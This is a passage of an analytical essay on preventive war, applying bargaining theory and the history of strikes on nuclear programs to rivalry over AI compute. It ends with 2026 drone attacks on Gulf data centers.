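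The two-period model assumes that the rising state dictates the later terms, which makes peace worth less to the declining state. But the result in the first row holds even without that assumption. If the declining state set the terms instead, and war would reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.1 as well, peace would be worth 1.3, which is still less than 1.7. A longer future makes war more likely. With ten periods left, a state whose chance of winning is about to drop from 0.4 to 0.1 would attack even if war reduced its payoff by 1, because war would be worth 3 and peace only 1. That may be why Japan attacked a much stronger United States in 1941, a case that Levy treats as an important exception to the rule that weaker states rarely start preventive wars.

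In the model, a state whose chance of winning will hold steady for a while has no reason to hurry. It can accept concessions and attack just before its chance falls, if it knows when that will happen. For compute, this suggests that an attack would come at the end of a construction window rather than the beginning. It also suggests an attack at the end of a training run, but a rival that doesn't know when the run will end may have to strike early or not at all.

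Unlike the war in the model, a strike on a data center only delays the owner's growth and does not settle the dispute. Suppose the delay lasts for a fraction f of the second period. With the numbers in the first row, the rival can insist on 0.8 during the delay and 0.1 afterwards. The strike is then worth 0.7f to the rival, minus its losses from striking, including the risk of retaliation. If the owner can recover in a tenth of the period, the gain before those losses is only 0.07. This calculation illustrates Levy's point about rebuilding and shows that the length of the delay matters as much as the size of the shift.

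### Windows that exist only in leaders' minds

Leaders act on their own estimates of the probabilities, which can be wrong. Suppose a state thinks it has a 0.9 chance of winning today when the true figure is 0.5, as in the last row of the table. It expects 1.7 from a war that is really worth 0.9, and it gives up a peace worth 1.1. It could also misjudge p₂, for instance by believing an opponent's boasts about a coming weapon. American fears about Minuteman came from an error of this kind, about the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

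Van Evera, who considers most windows imaginary, cites Japan's 1941 decision to attack the United States as an example of both a window and false optimism, in this case about the American will to fight. The two mistakes easily go together, because a state that exaggerates what it could win today will also exaggerate what it loses by waiting.

Windows also shorten diplomacy, whether or not they are real. A declining state wants to settle its disputes before its power fades, so it breaks off talks early and may leave its opponent no time to learn how far it will go. Van Evera's examples include the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939, in which the Finns underestimated Soviet determination. He also notes the political scientist Robert Gilpin's argument that rising states become more aggressive because they think their new power entitles them to more. The two-period model leaves out both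 dangers.

People tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and Levy thinks this could make preventive war more appealing to leaders who see their country in decline. But he also cites the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought politicians very unlikely to risk everything now for a speculative benefit many years away. By waiting, a leader can avoid the political consequences of attacking and leave the problem to a successor. Brodie's argument is stronger for a bunker that will take five years to build than for a training run that will end next month.

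### Visible and hidden build-ups

The explanation so far assumes that power shifts on its own, as it might through population growth, but a state chooses whether to build a weapon or a bunker. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's 2014 article "Known Unknowns" includes that choice in the theory. If the rival can see the work and would rather start a preventive war than let it finish, the rising state foresees the attack and does not begin building, so no war takes place.

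This changes if the rising state can build in secret. If war also takes 0.1 from the rising state in the first row of the table, that state gets 0.3 over the two periods if it stands still, 0.1 if it builds and the rival attacks, and 1.0 if it builds unnoticed. Building therefore gives it more on average unless the chance of being discovered and attacked is above about 78%. The rival can do the same calculation, so it has reason to attack on suspicion alone, and will sometimes attack a state that is building nothing. Debs and Monteiro applied this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which aimed to stop weapons programs that turned out not to exist.

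If their argument is right, building a bunker in plain sight is less dangerous than it looks, because an owner who expects an attack can stop building. A hidden training run is more likely to provoke a mistaken attack. But deterrence may work less well on data centers than on weapons programs, because companies want compute for commercial reasons and may never consider whether a foreign government will see a new campus as a threat. The owner may also doubt that the rival would attack, and realize its mistake too late to stop.

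A rising state could also bargain over the source of its power. Thomas Chadefaux, in "Bargaining over Power" (2011), showed that shifts in power never lead to war when both sides are fully informed and can negotiate about what makes them strong. In the first row, the rising state would only have to limit its growth so that the rival's chance of winning stayed at 0.8 or higher. Fearon had noticed a similar practice in old European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains so that they would not attack it.

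Chadefaux expected such bargains to fail when third parties, domestic politics or the nature of the asset made them too difficult. Powell discusses a further obstacle, from another of Fearon's models, in which states bargain over territory that gives them military strength. If strength rises smoothly with territory, the two sides can trade land in small slices without ever fighting. But if one slice contains a mountain pass that makes its owner much stronger, they may fight over that slice. Chips are easy to divide. But if a model suddenly became far more dangerous at some level of training, the slice of compute needed to reach that level would be like the mountain pass, and a treaty would have to stop well short of it.

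### How often states attack through windows

The historian A. J. P. Taylor claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. If he was right, closing windows would explain many wars, but his claim doesn't show how often they lead to war. Historians usually start from wars and look backward for motives, so they miss the windows that closed without one. Britain did not fight the United States as the Americans overtook it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States attacked neither the Soviet Union nor China to keep them from getting nuclear weapons.

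Richard Ned Lebow asked in 1984 whether states exploit windows of opportunity. He compared historical cases in which a state held a temporary military advantage and found that the advantage alone seldom led it to attack. This is evidence against the popular idea that weakness invites aggression. Levy pointed out that it is a flawed test of the preventive motive, because Lebow chose his cases mainly for a favorable military balance and paid less attention to whether leaders feared a coming decline. A state that is ahead and expects to stay ahead does not face a closing window.

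In 1995 Dan Reiter examined 67 wars since 1815 and found only three that were preemptive, meaning that they began because one side expected an imminent attack. These were the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. A looser definition would add Hitler's attacks on neutral countries in 1940, but preemptive wars would still be rare. Fearon's theory gives a reason for this. The advantage of striking first rules out any stable peace only if it exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war. If a state's chance of winning was 0.6 when it struck first and 0.4 when it struck second, those costs would have to be below 0.2 of the value of the prize, and few wars have costs that low. Reiter's result is little evidence about preventive attacks, though, because they don't require a first-strike advantage.

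Two statistical studies tested the preventive motive directly and reached different results. One of them, by Douglas Lemke in 2003, compared shifts in an overall index of national power with the outbreak of war, and found little sign that declining states started wars to stop their decline. Levy objects that such an index cannot register sudden changes. Japan attacked Russia in 1904 partly because the Trans-Siberian Railway was about to let Russia bring far more force to East Asia, and Israel attacked Egypt in 1956 after it had bought a large quantity of Czech arms. Neither the railway nor the arms purchase would show up clearly in figures on population, industry and the size of armies, and a new data center wouldn't either.

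In 2015, Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson estimated the shifts in power that states could have expected beforehand, rather than the shifts that actually occurred, and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. A successful preventive war stops the shift in power, so measuring only actual shifts misses the cases the theory is about. Bell and Johnson's measure is therefore closer to the theory than Lemke's, and their result deserves more weight. However, it concerns changes in conventional military strength, and war remains rare even when the risk is higher.

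Regime type may matter too. Randall Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) found that declining authoritarian leaders had preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. Levy considers the claim about democracies too strong, but finds it plausible that they are more reluctant to start such wars. Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt is also hard to reconcile with Schweller's claim. None of these studies can be used to estimate the probability of an attack on a data center, but they suggest that a closing window raises the risk of war and that most windows close without one. Strikes on unfinished nuclear programs are a closer parallel to AI, because the attackers aimed to destroy a facility rather than to conquer a country.

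### Whether AI could shift power enough

In 2025, Fearon and another scholar of war applied this kind of reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a very wide range of tasks at least as well as people. In his essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI would not let its owner dominate a country with well-protected nuclear weapons, and that fear of such domination therefore doesn't justify an all-out race or an attack.

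To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state with AGI would need either a first strike that destroyed virtually every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defense. Fearon doubts that AGI could provide high confidence in such a strike. Thousands of steps would have to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions. Meanwhile, the other side could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and hide weapons in new places. Even against a perfect missile shield, a country could try to smuggle bombs in. Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with that of the United States but whose arsenal makes an invasion extremely dangerous. By this reasoning, even enormous economic growth would not let a state with AGI impose its will on China or the United States.

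Fearon denies both of the model's conditions for a closing window to cause a war. A nuclear-armed state that falls behind in AI can still refuse demands on its vital interests, so the later peace is not as bad as in the first row. And a war would do far more damage than the prize is worth. His argument is convincing on conquest but less complete on other outcomes. He accepts that AGI could help a state seize territory of marginal importance to a nuclear-armed opponent, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. He also sets aside the possibility of an AI that could control people's minds, though he admits there might be no defense against it. Fearon's 1995 theory requires only that the declining state expects worse terms, and a country can lose a lot of influence without any danger of invasion.

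A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, starts from the same 1995 article but is more pessimistic. It finds a significant risk of war in the period before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of the commitment problem. The disagreement is mostly about how much power superintelligence would bring. If it would overcome nuclear deterrence, as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, the shift in power would be enormous and rapid, which is dangerous according to Fearon's theory. The shift would be smaller if nuclear deterrence held, as Fearon expects, and the two sides would then have a better chance of settling by agreement.

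In the same collection, Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, regards preventive attack as the most likely route from an AI race to war, but thinks that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than the technology's actual progress. Even if Fearon is right, a frightened government that does not believe him may still attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military uses of AGI, though he notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate them to attract investment.

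Mueller also separates the motive for an attack from the decision to carry it out. A government alarmed by a rival's progress still has to conclude that force will help, and deterrence has usually prevented wars between great powers because they would so plainly bring heavy losses. A government that expects to copy the leader's work might even prefer to let the leader finish. He is less confident that deterrence will prevent small or deniable attacks, such as sabotage and cyberattacks, because the attacker may hope to escape punishment. In the model, these attacks have a low c, which makes even a short delay worth having, so a rival might try sabotage where it would never consider a missile strike.

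## Strikes on nuclear programs before they were finished or out of reach

Like AI compute, nuclear programs depend on large, expensive sites that take years to build. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Many of these attacks took place during wars that had begun for other reasons.

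An attacker may face two kinds of deadline. The start-up deadline is the date when a facility begins to work, for example when engineers load fuel into a reactor. The immunity deadline is the date when the attacker can no longer destroy the facility, usually because the owner has put it too deep underground. Political speeches often treat the two as the same, but each deadline affects a different part of the attacker's calculation. Bombs can still destroy a reactor after it starts, but the attack may spread radiation. Once a plant is immune, an attack takes as much effort and risk as before but achieves far less.

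For AI, the completion of a bunker full of chips would be an immunity deadline. The end of a decisive training run would be partly a completion deadline and partly an immunity deadline, because the owner would have a working model and could copy it to places the attacker cannot reach.

### Striking before a facility starts to work

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. This was a deployment of finished weapons rather than a program to make them, but the first White House discussions focused mainly on when the missiles would become operational. On October 16 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that any air strike had to come before then, because he did not believe the Air Force could later destroy all the missiles before Soviet crews fired some. Intelligence officers initially thought the sites needed up to two more weeks. Three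 days later they judged that crews could launch some of the missiles within 18 hours.

General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Kennedy that a strike could destroy at best 90% of the missiles the United States had found in Cuba. If a strike had an independent 90% chance of destroying each of 24 launchers, it would have only an 8% chance of destroying them all. Kennedy also expected the Soviet Union to respond to an attack by moving against West Berlin. He chose a naval blockade. By October 27 all 24 launchers for the medium-range missiles were operational, so the chance to strike before they were ready had passed. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

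On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, before it started up. The Israeli government feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. It explained afterwards that the reactor would have started up by July or September, and that bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. It said no Israeli government could have ordered such a strike, so waiting would have meant accepting the reactor permanently.

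Prime Minister Menachem Begin had another deadline, because an election was three weeks away and he doubted that his opponent, Shimon Peres, would order the raid. We can't tell which deadline mattered more to the choice of June. Iraq could do little to retaliate because it had no border with Israel and was at war with Iran. Iranian aircraft had bombed the site the previous September but done little damage.

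Israel's next such target was a reactor that North Korea had helped build at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence later described it as nearly ready to operate. In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush wrote in his memoir *Decision Points* that he refused because the CIA had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. The agency was sure about the reactor but had not found a plant to extract plutonium from its fuel. Israel destroyed the reactor on September 6, 2007.

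Syria had missiles that could hit Israeli cities with chemical weapons. Israel reduced the risk of retaliation by saying nothing in public, which let President Bashar al-Assad deny that he had lost a reactor and spared him the pressure to respond. He did not retaliate, and Israel admitted to the raid only in 2018. Israel and the United States had much the same intelligence and faced the same deadline, but only Israel regarded a Syrian bomb as a threat to its existence.

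### Fordow and the zone of immunity

Fordow is a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain near the Iranian city of Qom. Enrichment plants use centrifuges to concentrate the rare form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations generally use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons need about 90%. The United States, Britain and France revealed in 2009 that Iran was building Fordow in secret. Its halls lie under roughly 80 meters of rock, deeper than any Israeli bomb could reach.

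In November 2011 Ehud Barak, then Israel's defense minister, told CNN that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity", and that in about nine months nobody would be able to do anything practical about its program. He was concerned about how widely Iran's facilities were dispersed as well as how deep they were, and said Iran was spreading the work over many more sites. His deadline was the date after which Israel could not stop Iran from building a bomb, even if it learned that Iran had decided to, regardless of when Iran might build one. Iran began enriching uranium at Fordow within weeks of the interview.

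Only Israel faced the deadline, because the United States had larger bombs and could wait longer. The Obama administration asked Israel to rely on the United States to act if necessary. But Israel could not make a future president keep that promise, so it faced a commitment problem with its own ally.

Israel still did not attack. In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak said that he and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had wanted to, but that the head of the army would not confirm in 2010 that his forces were ready, two ministers changed their minds in 2011, and the planned date in 2012 clashed with a joint exercise with American troops. Several heads of the Israeli security services had also opposed an attack. Iran stopped enriching uranium at Fordow under an international agreement in 2015, and resumed in 2019 after the United States left it. No one bombed the plant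 until more than a decade after Barak's deadline had passed.

The largest American bunker-busting bomb, the GBU-57, weighs about 13,600 kilograms. In January 2012 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon did not think the bomb was powerful enough for Fordow, Iran's underground enrichment plant, and wanted money to improve the weapon. A bunker's safety depends on the attacker's weapons as well as its depth, so a plant that is out of reach when it opens may come within reach later, which would extend the deadline for a strike.

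### The strikes of June 2025

Israel began a 12-day air campaign against Iran on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined it on June 22. Netanyahu's stated reason was closer to a start-up deadline than to an immunity deadline. He said Iran had begun to turn its enriched uranium into a weapon and could have one within a year, perhaps within a few months. He also cited Iran's plans to mass-produce ballistic missiles. But in March, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that American intelligence agencies did not believe Iran was building a nuclear weapon.

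Iran's ability to hit back had fallen not long before the strikes. In 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets had long been Iran's main means of retaliation, and had destroyed important Iranian air defenses. Fordow's depth cannot explain the date of the strikes, because the plant had first enriched uranium more than 13 years earlier.

American bombers dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow and two on Natanz, an older enrichment site. The campaign destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan whose condition is unclear, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, lists seven affected facilities that had contained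 nuclear material, including plants for converting uranium and making fuel, as well as an unfinished reactor at Khondab. Another 13 declared facilities were unaffected.

The fate of Iran's uranium is much less clear. When the attacks began, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, which could be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. A year later the agency could not say how much was left or where it was. In February 2026, satellite images had shown regular vehicle traffic at the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of the uranium. Enriched uranium, like the weights of an AI model, can be moved away from the machines that made it.

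The attacks also ended most inspections. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025 and has since let inspectors into none of the bombed sites, as Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports. Iran had declared the Isfahan enrichment plant just before the war, and inspectors were due there on the day the bombing started. In November 2026 they still did not know exactly where the plant was. Israel and the United States had set the program back, but they were much less able to measure what remained of it.

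### The war of 2026 and the site under the mountain

On February 28, 2026, two days after a round of indirect American-Iranian talks in Geneva, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. This time Netanyahu cited an immunity deadline. He told Fox News that after the 2025 strikes Iran had begun building underground bunkers that would make its missile and nuclear programs "immune within months", and that it would be impossible to act later if nobody acted now. Barak had made almost the same argument about Iran in 2011.

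No other leader has so plainly tied the start of a war to a construction window. But a leader who has just started a war benefits from saying it could not wait. American officials gave several other reasons, including Iran's missiles and an expectation that Iran would hit American bases once Israel attacked. Netanyahu said in the same interview that the Iranian government was at its weakest in 47 years, which would have been a reason to attack even if Iran had not been digging.

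The choice of targets also casts doubt on the bunkers as the main reason for the attacks. The Associated Press reported that the opening attacks killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and targeted Revolutionary Guard command facilities, air defenses, missile and drone launch sites, and airfields. Nuclear sites appear to have been a smaller part of the campaign. Using satellite images, the IAEA found damage to the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant, severe damage to a plant at Khondab that makes heavy water for reactors, and a damaged structure about 350 meters from the Bushehr power reactor.

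The known nuclear site that best fits Netanyahu's description is Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex near Natanz that analysts believe is deeper than Fordow. Iran announced the project after an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020. Iranian officials blamed sabotage and said they would build the replacement inside the mountains. If the explosion was sabotage, that earlier attack helped create the new immunity deadline.

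The United States did not bomb Pickaxe Mountain in June 2025 or in the campaign that began in February 2026 (Cook, *Trump eyes Pickaxe Mountain in fresh Iran threat*, 2026). Bermudez (*New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*, 2026) found more construction there in 2026 than at any earlier time. President Trump promised in July to strike the site "pretty soon" (Scripps News, *Trump vows US will strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain 'pretty soon'*, 2026). In late November he said that the United States "would absolutely hit" it but had seen no real activity there (The Jerusalem Post, *Pickaxe Mountain will be target if US strikes Iran again*). His claim about activity is hard to reconcile with Bermudez's images unless he meant nuclear work rather than construction.

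A government that expects its weapons to improve has less reason to hurry. Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has rushed to test munitions that may go deeper than the GBU-57. If they work, the United States may be able to destroy the Pickaxe Mountain tunnels after Iran finishes them, when they would contain more equipment. If they don't, American leaders may conclude that they waited too long. When a site becomes immune to attack depends on how fast one side digs and how fast the other improves its bombs, and neither can be sure who is ahead.

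### Windows that governments let pass

Until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Some Americans wanted to preserve that monopoly by force. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project to build the bomb, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the capacity to make atomic weapons in any country that was not a firm ally, before that country became a threat.

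President Truman's government never came close to attacking the Soviet nuclear program. It had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, it did not know where many of the Soviet nuclear plants were, and it expected the Soviet army to overrun Western Europe in a war. NSC-68, the 1950 paper that named 1954 as the year of maximum danger, rejected a preventive war. It said that bombing alone was unlikely to make Moscow surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

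The Americans also thought they had more time. In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the Soviets would most likely have their first bomb in mid-1953, almost four years later than they actually did.

The United States planned more seriously for action against China's program. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing it or sending in covert paramilitary teams, and American officials discussed military action with leaders from Taiwan, according to the National Security Archive's (2001) summary of *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000). In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept an American attack on it, but Khrushchev was not interested.

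A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would change little. China could not use it against American forces without inviting a far larger nuclear attack. Even with intercontinental missiles, China would remain much weaker than the United States, which would still face the kind of border wars and revolutions it already faced, according to passages in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). The National Security Archive notes that the study did identify a direct military value for China in deterring an attack on its territory. The study's main author was Robert H. Johnson, who criticized the Minuteman scare twenty years later in "Periods of Peril".

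In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They left open bombing China's nuclear plants if a war began for some other reason. China first tested a bomb on October 16. A strike might have missed the most important plant, because American analysts expected a plutonium bomb and China had used enriched uranium. But the advisers' main reason for not attacking was that they expected the bomb to shift power only slightly, which is enough to keep the peace according to the theory of preventive war.

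The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear program in 1969, after Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb and had some missiles and bombers, so Soviet planners could not be confident of destroying every weapon. The Soviet Union would also have had to fight an enormous army, and President Nixon did not want China defeated. The threat may have been partly a bluff. China agreed to border talks that autumn, so Moscow gained something from it without carrying it out.

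North Korea's conventional weapons helped deter a strike on its nuclear program in 1994. The Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb the reactor complex at Yongbyon, where the North Koreans were removing fuel that contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Defense Secretary William Perry believed the raid would destroy its targets, but he expected it to start a war in which North Korean artillery would fire on Seoul, so he preferred sanctions. Former president Jimmy Carter's visit to Pyongyang then reopened negotiations.

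### Which programs states attack

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Fuhrmann and Kreps studied the conditions that make an attack on a nuclear program more likely. They used data on every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. Including abandoned plans enlarges the sample and avoids some of the bias of looking only at attacks.

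Fuhrmann and Kreps found that states were more likely to attack another state's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if their foreign policy interests diverged, or if the country with the program was highly autocratic. They take all three as signs that the attacker felt seriously threatened. They found very little evidence that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation held states back. The later attacks on Syria and Iran fit this pattern, since both were autocracies and long-standing enemies of Israel.

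The finding on retaliation fits poorly with the view that Seoul's exposure to retaliation protected Yongbyon, partly because of what the study measures. The Clinton administration seriously considered an attack in 1994 and then stepped back, so the episode counts as support for the idea that threatened states consider attacking. Counting such plans does not show that fear of a wider war helped to stop this one. Attacks outside an existing war are too rare for statistics to settle what separates them from abandoned plans. Most of the programs belonged to countries that had no nuclear weapons yet, so the study is a much better test of conventional retaliation than of nuclear retaliation.

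Fuhrmann and Kreps give good reason to doubt that the threat of ordinary military retaliation reliably deters attacks on nuclear programs. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 even though it expected a missile bombardment. Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles over the following days, killing about 30 people in Israel, and Israel attacked again eight months later.

### Whether the strikes delayed the programs

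A strike destroys work that the owner has already done, but it may also persuade him to work harder. Let W be the work left before a strike, L the work that the strike destroys, r the owner's pace before it and r′ his pace afterwards. The delay is

D = (W + L)/r′ − W/r

Suppose a program has ten years of work left at its current pace, and a strike destroys three years' worth. At the same pace, the owner finishes three years late. If he works 30% faster, he finishes on time, and if he doubles his pace, he finishes three and a half years early. But if only one year of work was left, he would have to work four times as fast to finish on time. A strike is therefore most likely to backfire against a program that is far from finished and that its owner has not yet put much effort into.

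*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, while forcing Iraq onto a harder technical route. The new program was very inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make nuclear weapons. Braut-Hegghammer had access to material that became available only after the American invasion of 2003. According to The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, this material showed that Iraq's program was drifting before the raid and had inconsistent political support. The reactor was also poorly suited to weapons work. If Iraq had tried to make plutonium in it anyway, inspectors might have noticed, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

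Other scholars think the raid helped Israel more. In "Attacking the Atom" (2011), Kreps and Fuhrmann compared wartime and peacetime attacks and judged that several had delayed the target's progress, with Osirak among the modest successes. The same year, Hal Brands and David Palkki published captured Iraqi records in which Saddam Hussein talked before the raid about wanting nuclear weapons for use in a struggle with Israel. The raid deprived him of a reactor, and if he was already determined to have a bomb, it cannot have given him that ambition.

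Both sides agree that the raid destroyed one route to the bomb and that Iraq afterwards put far more people and money into another, so neither can claim that the raid ended the threat. They disagree about how much of that effort Saddam would have made without the raid, which cannot be established with certainty from any document. Braut-Hegghammer's account of the state of the program is stronger evidence than Saddam's early remarks, since many leaders talk about weapons they never seriously try to build.

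Al-Kibar is a clearer success. Syria bulldozed the site and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. A civil war soon preoccupied the country, and the Islamic State captured the area during the fighting. The raid destroyed a nearly finished facility that Syria could not easily replace without foreign help, and a public campaign to rebuild it was unlikely because few people knew about the program.

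The results in Iran are still uncertain. In 2025 the Pentagon estimated that the American strikes had set the program back by about two years, while a leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency suggested a few months. The longer figure seems more accurate for the plants that were hit. A year later, satellite images showed little movement at Natanz, Isfahan or Fordow, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026). The second war makes it impossible to know how much of this delay the first one caused.

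A country with experienced engineers, an unaccounted-for stockpile and a deeper tunnel does not have to repair its old plants. Netanyahu said in May 2026 that the war was "not over" because nuclear material remained in Iran (Roy 2026, *Netanyahu says war with Iran isn’t over, need to secure uranium*). The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can drive a program underground and leave the attacker with a false sense of security, and the part about going underground already fits Iran.

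### What separated strikes from restraint

| Target | Deadline | How the target's side could hit back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | First bomb | Invade Western Europe | No attack |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Missiles operational | Soviet nuclear weapons, move on Berlin | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | First bomb | Large army | No attack |
| China, 1969 | Growing arsenal | A few nuclear weapons, large army | No attack |
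| Iraq, 1981 | Reactor start-up | Very little | Israeli attack |
| North Korea, 1994 | Plutonium leaves the reactor | Artillery near Seoul | No attack |
| Syria, 2007 | Reactor start-up | Chemical weapons on missiles | Israeli attack |
| Iran, 2011–12 | Immunity of Fordow | Missiles, Hezbollah at full strength | No attack |
| Iran, 2025 | Alleged work on a weapon | Missiles, Hezbollah weakened | Israeli and American attack |
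| Iran, 2026 | Immunity of new bunkers | Missiles, weakened government | Israeli and American attack |

Almost every row includes a deadline, so deadlines alone do not distinguish the attacks from the cases of restraint. The owner's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons distinguishes them better, because no state in the table attacked a program or missile site whose owner could do so. One exception outside the table is Iraq, which fired missiles toward the Israeli reactor at Dimona in February 1991, although Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. But Iraq was already under heavy bombing by an American-led coalition and had much less to lose. Nuclear weapons seem to protect a site well against an attack that would start a war, but less well once a war is under way.

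The threat of conventional retaliation can also deter strikes, though less consistently. The best comparison is Iran in 2012 and 2025, since the main attacker, the target and the buried plant were the same. Israel held back in 2012, when Hezbollah was strong, and attacked in 2025, after Hezbollah had been weakened. But by 2025 Iran also had far more highly enriched uranium and the United States was willing to join the attack, so Hezbollah's weakness doesn't fully explain the change. Syria's missiles did not deter Israel from striking al-Kibar, partly because Israel found a way to make retaliation less likely.

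Vulnerable nuclear programs aren't always attacked. In early 1964, China had no nuclear weapons and could not have reached the American mainland, but the United States decided it could tolerate a Chinese bomb. George W. Bush reached a similar decision about Syria. The governments that did attack thought the finished program would be intolerable, believed they could find and destroy its main facilities, and did not expect nuclear retaliation.

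The United States and China, which have many of the world's largest AI sites, both have nuclear weapons. Their closest precedents are therefore the cases in which states held back from striking, provided that an attack on a data center would seem serious enough to risk nuclear war. The United Arab Emirates has no nuclear weapons, and the American troops based there did not stop Iran from attacking data centers in the Gulf.

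## What destroying data centers achieves

Attacking data centers before the window closes helps a rival only if the attack delays their owner long enough to matter. There was little evidence about such delays before 2026 because, according to the newsletter Memorandum, no state had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime. That year Iran, Russia and Ukraine all did so, and a researcher published a quantitative model of the effects of much larger strikes on the United States and China.

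### Iran's attacks on Amazon

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a fire broke out at a data center in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. 404 Media reported that AWS blamed unspecified "objects" and expected to restore the connection within several hours. On March 2, AWS confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its Emirati sites and that a drone strike close to a third site, in Bahrain, had also caused damage, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Fortune (2026) reported that the drones damaged buildings and power supplies, and that water from the fire-suppression systems did further damage.

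AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. The drones knocked out two of the three Emirati zones at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this defeated the standard recovery plans, which rely on another zone taking over. Such plans assume that zones fail independently, which is usually true of accidents, but an attacker can choose to hit two zones in the same night. The same assumption was a problem in the silo arithmetic.

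The outage was expected to last hours but had gone on for more than half a year by mid-September, when AWS announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline by then. AWS said it was replacing the equipment but gave no date. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. The permanent losses fell on those who had kept everything in one place, which an AI developer could easily avoid by storing copies of its weights elsewhere.

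The damaged sites provided general cloud services, and nobody has reported that the attacks interrupted the training of an important AI model. The attacks also destroyed very little of Amazon's capacity. The company plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and announced a third Louisiana campus a few weeks before it gave up on the Emirati data.

The attacks may have done more to discourage future projects in the Gulf. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of the giant campus planned for Abu Dhabi and eventually to take a fifth of its capacity. By September it had not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to the Wall Street Journal report *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026).

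Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. On March 31 Iran named 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, according to flyingpenguin's blog post *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*. Iran has also threatened the Abu Dhabi campus by name. In October its security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables serving them would be targets if the fighting resumed, as Connor Martin recounts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

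### Ukraine's attacks on Russian data centers

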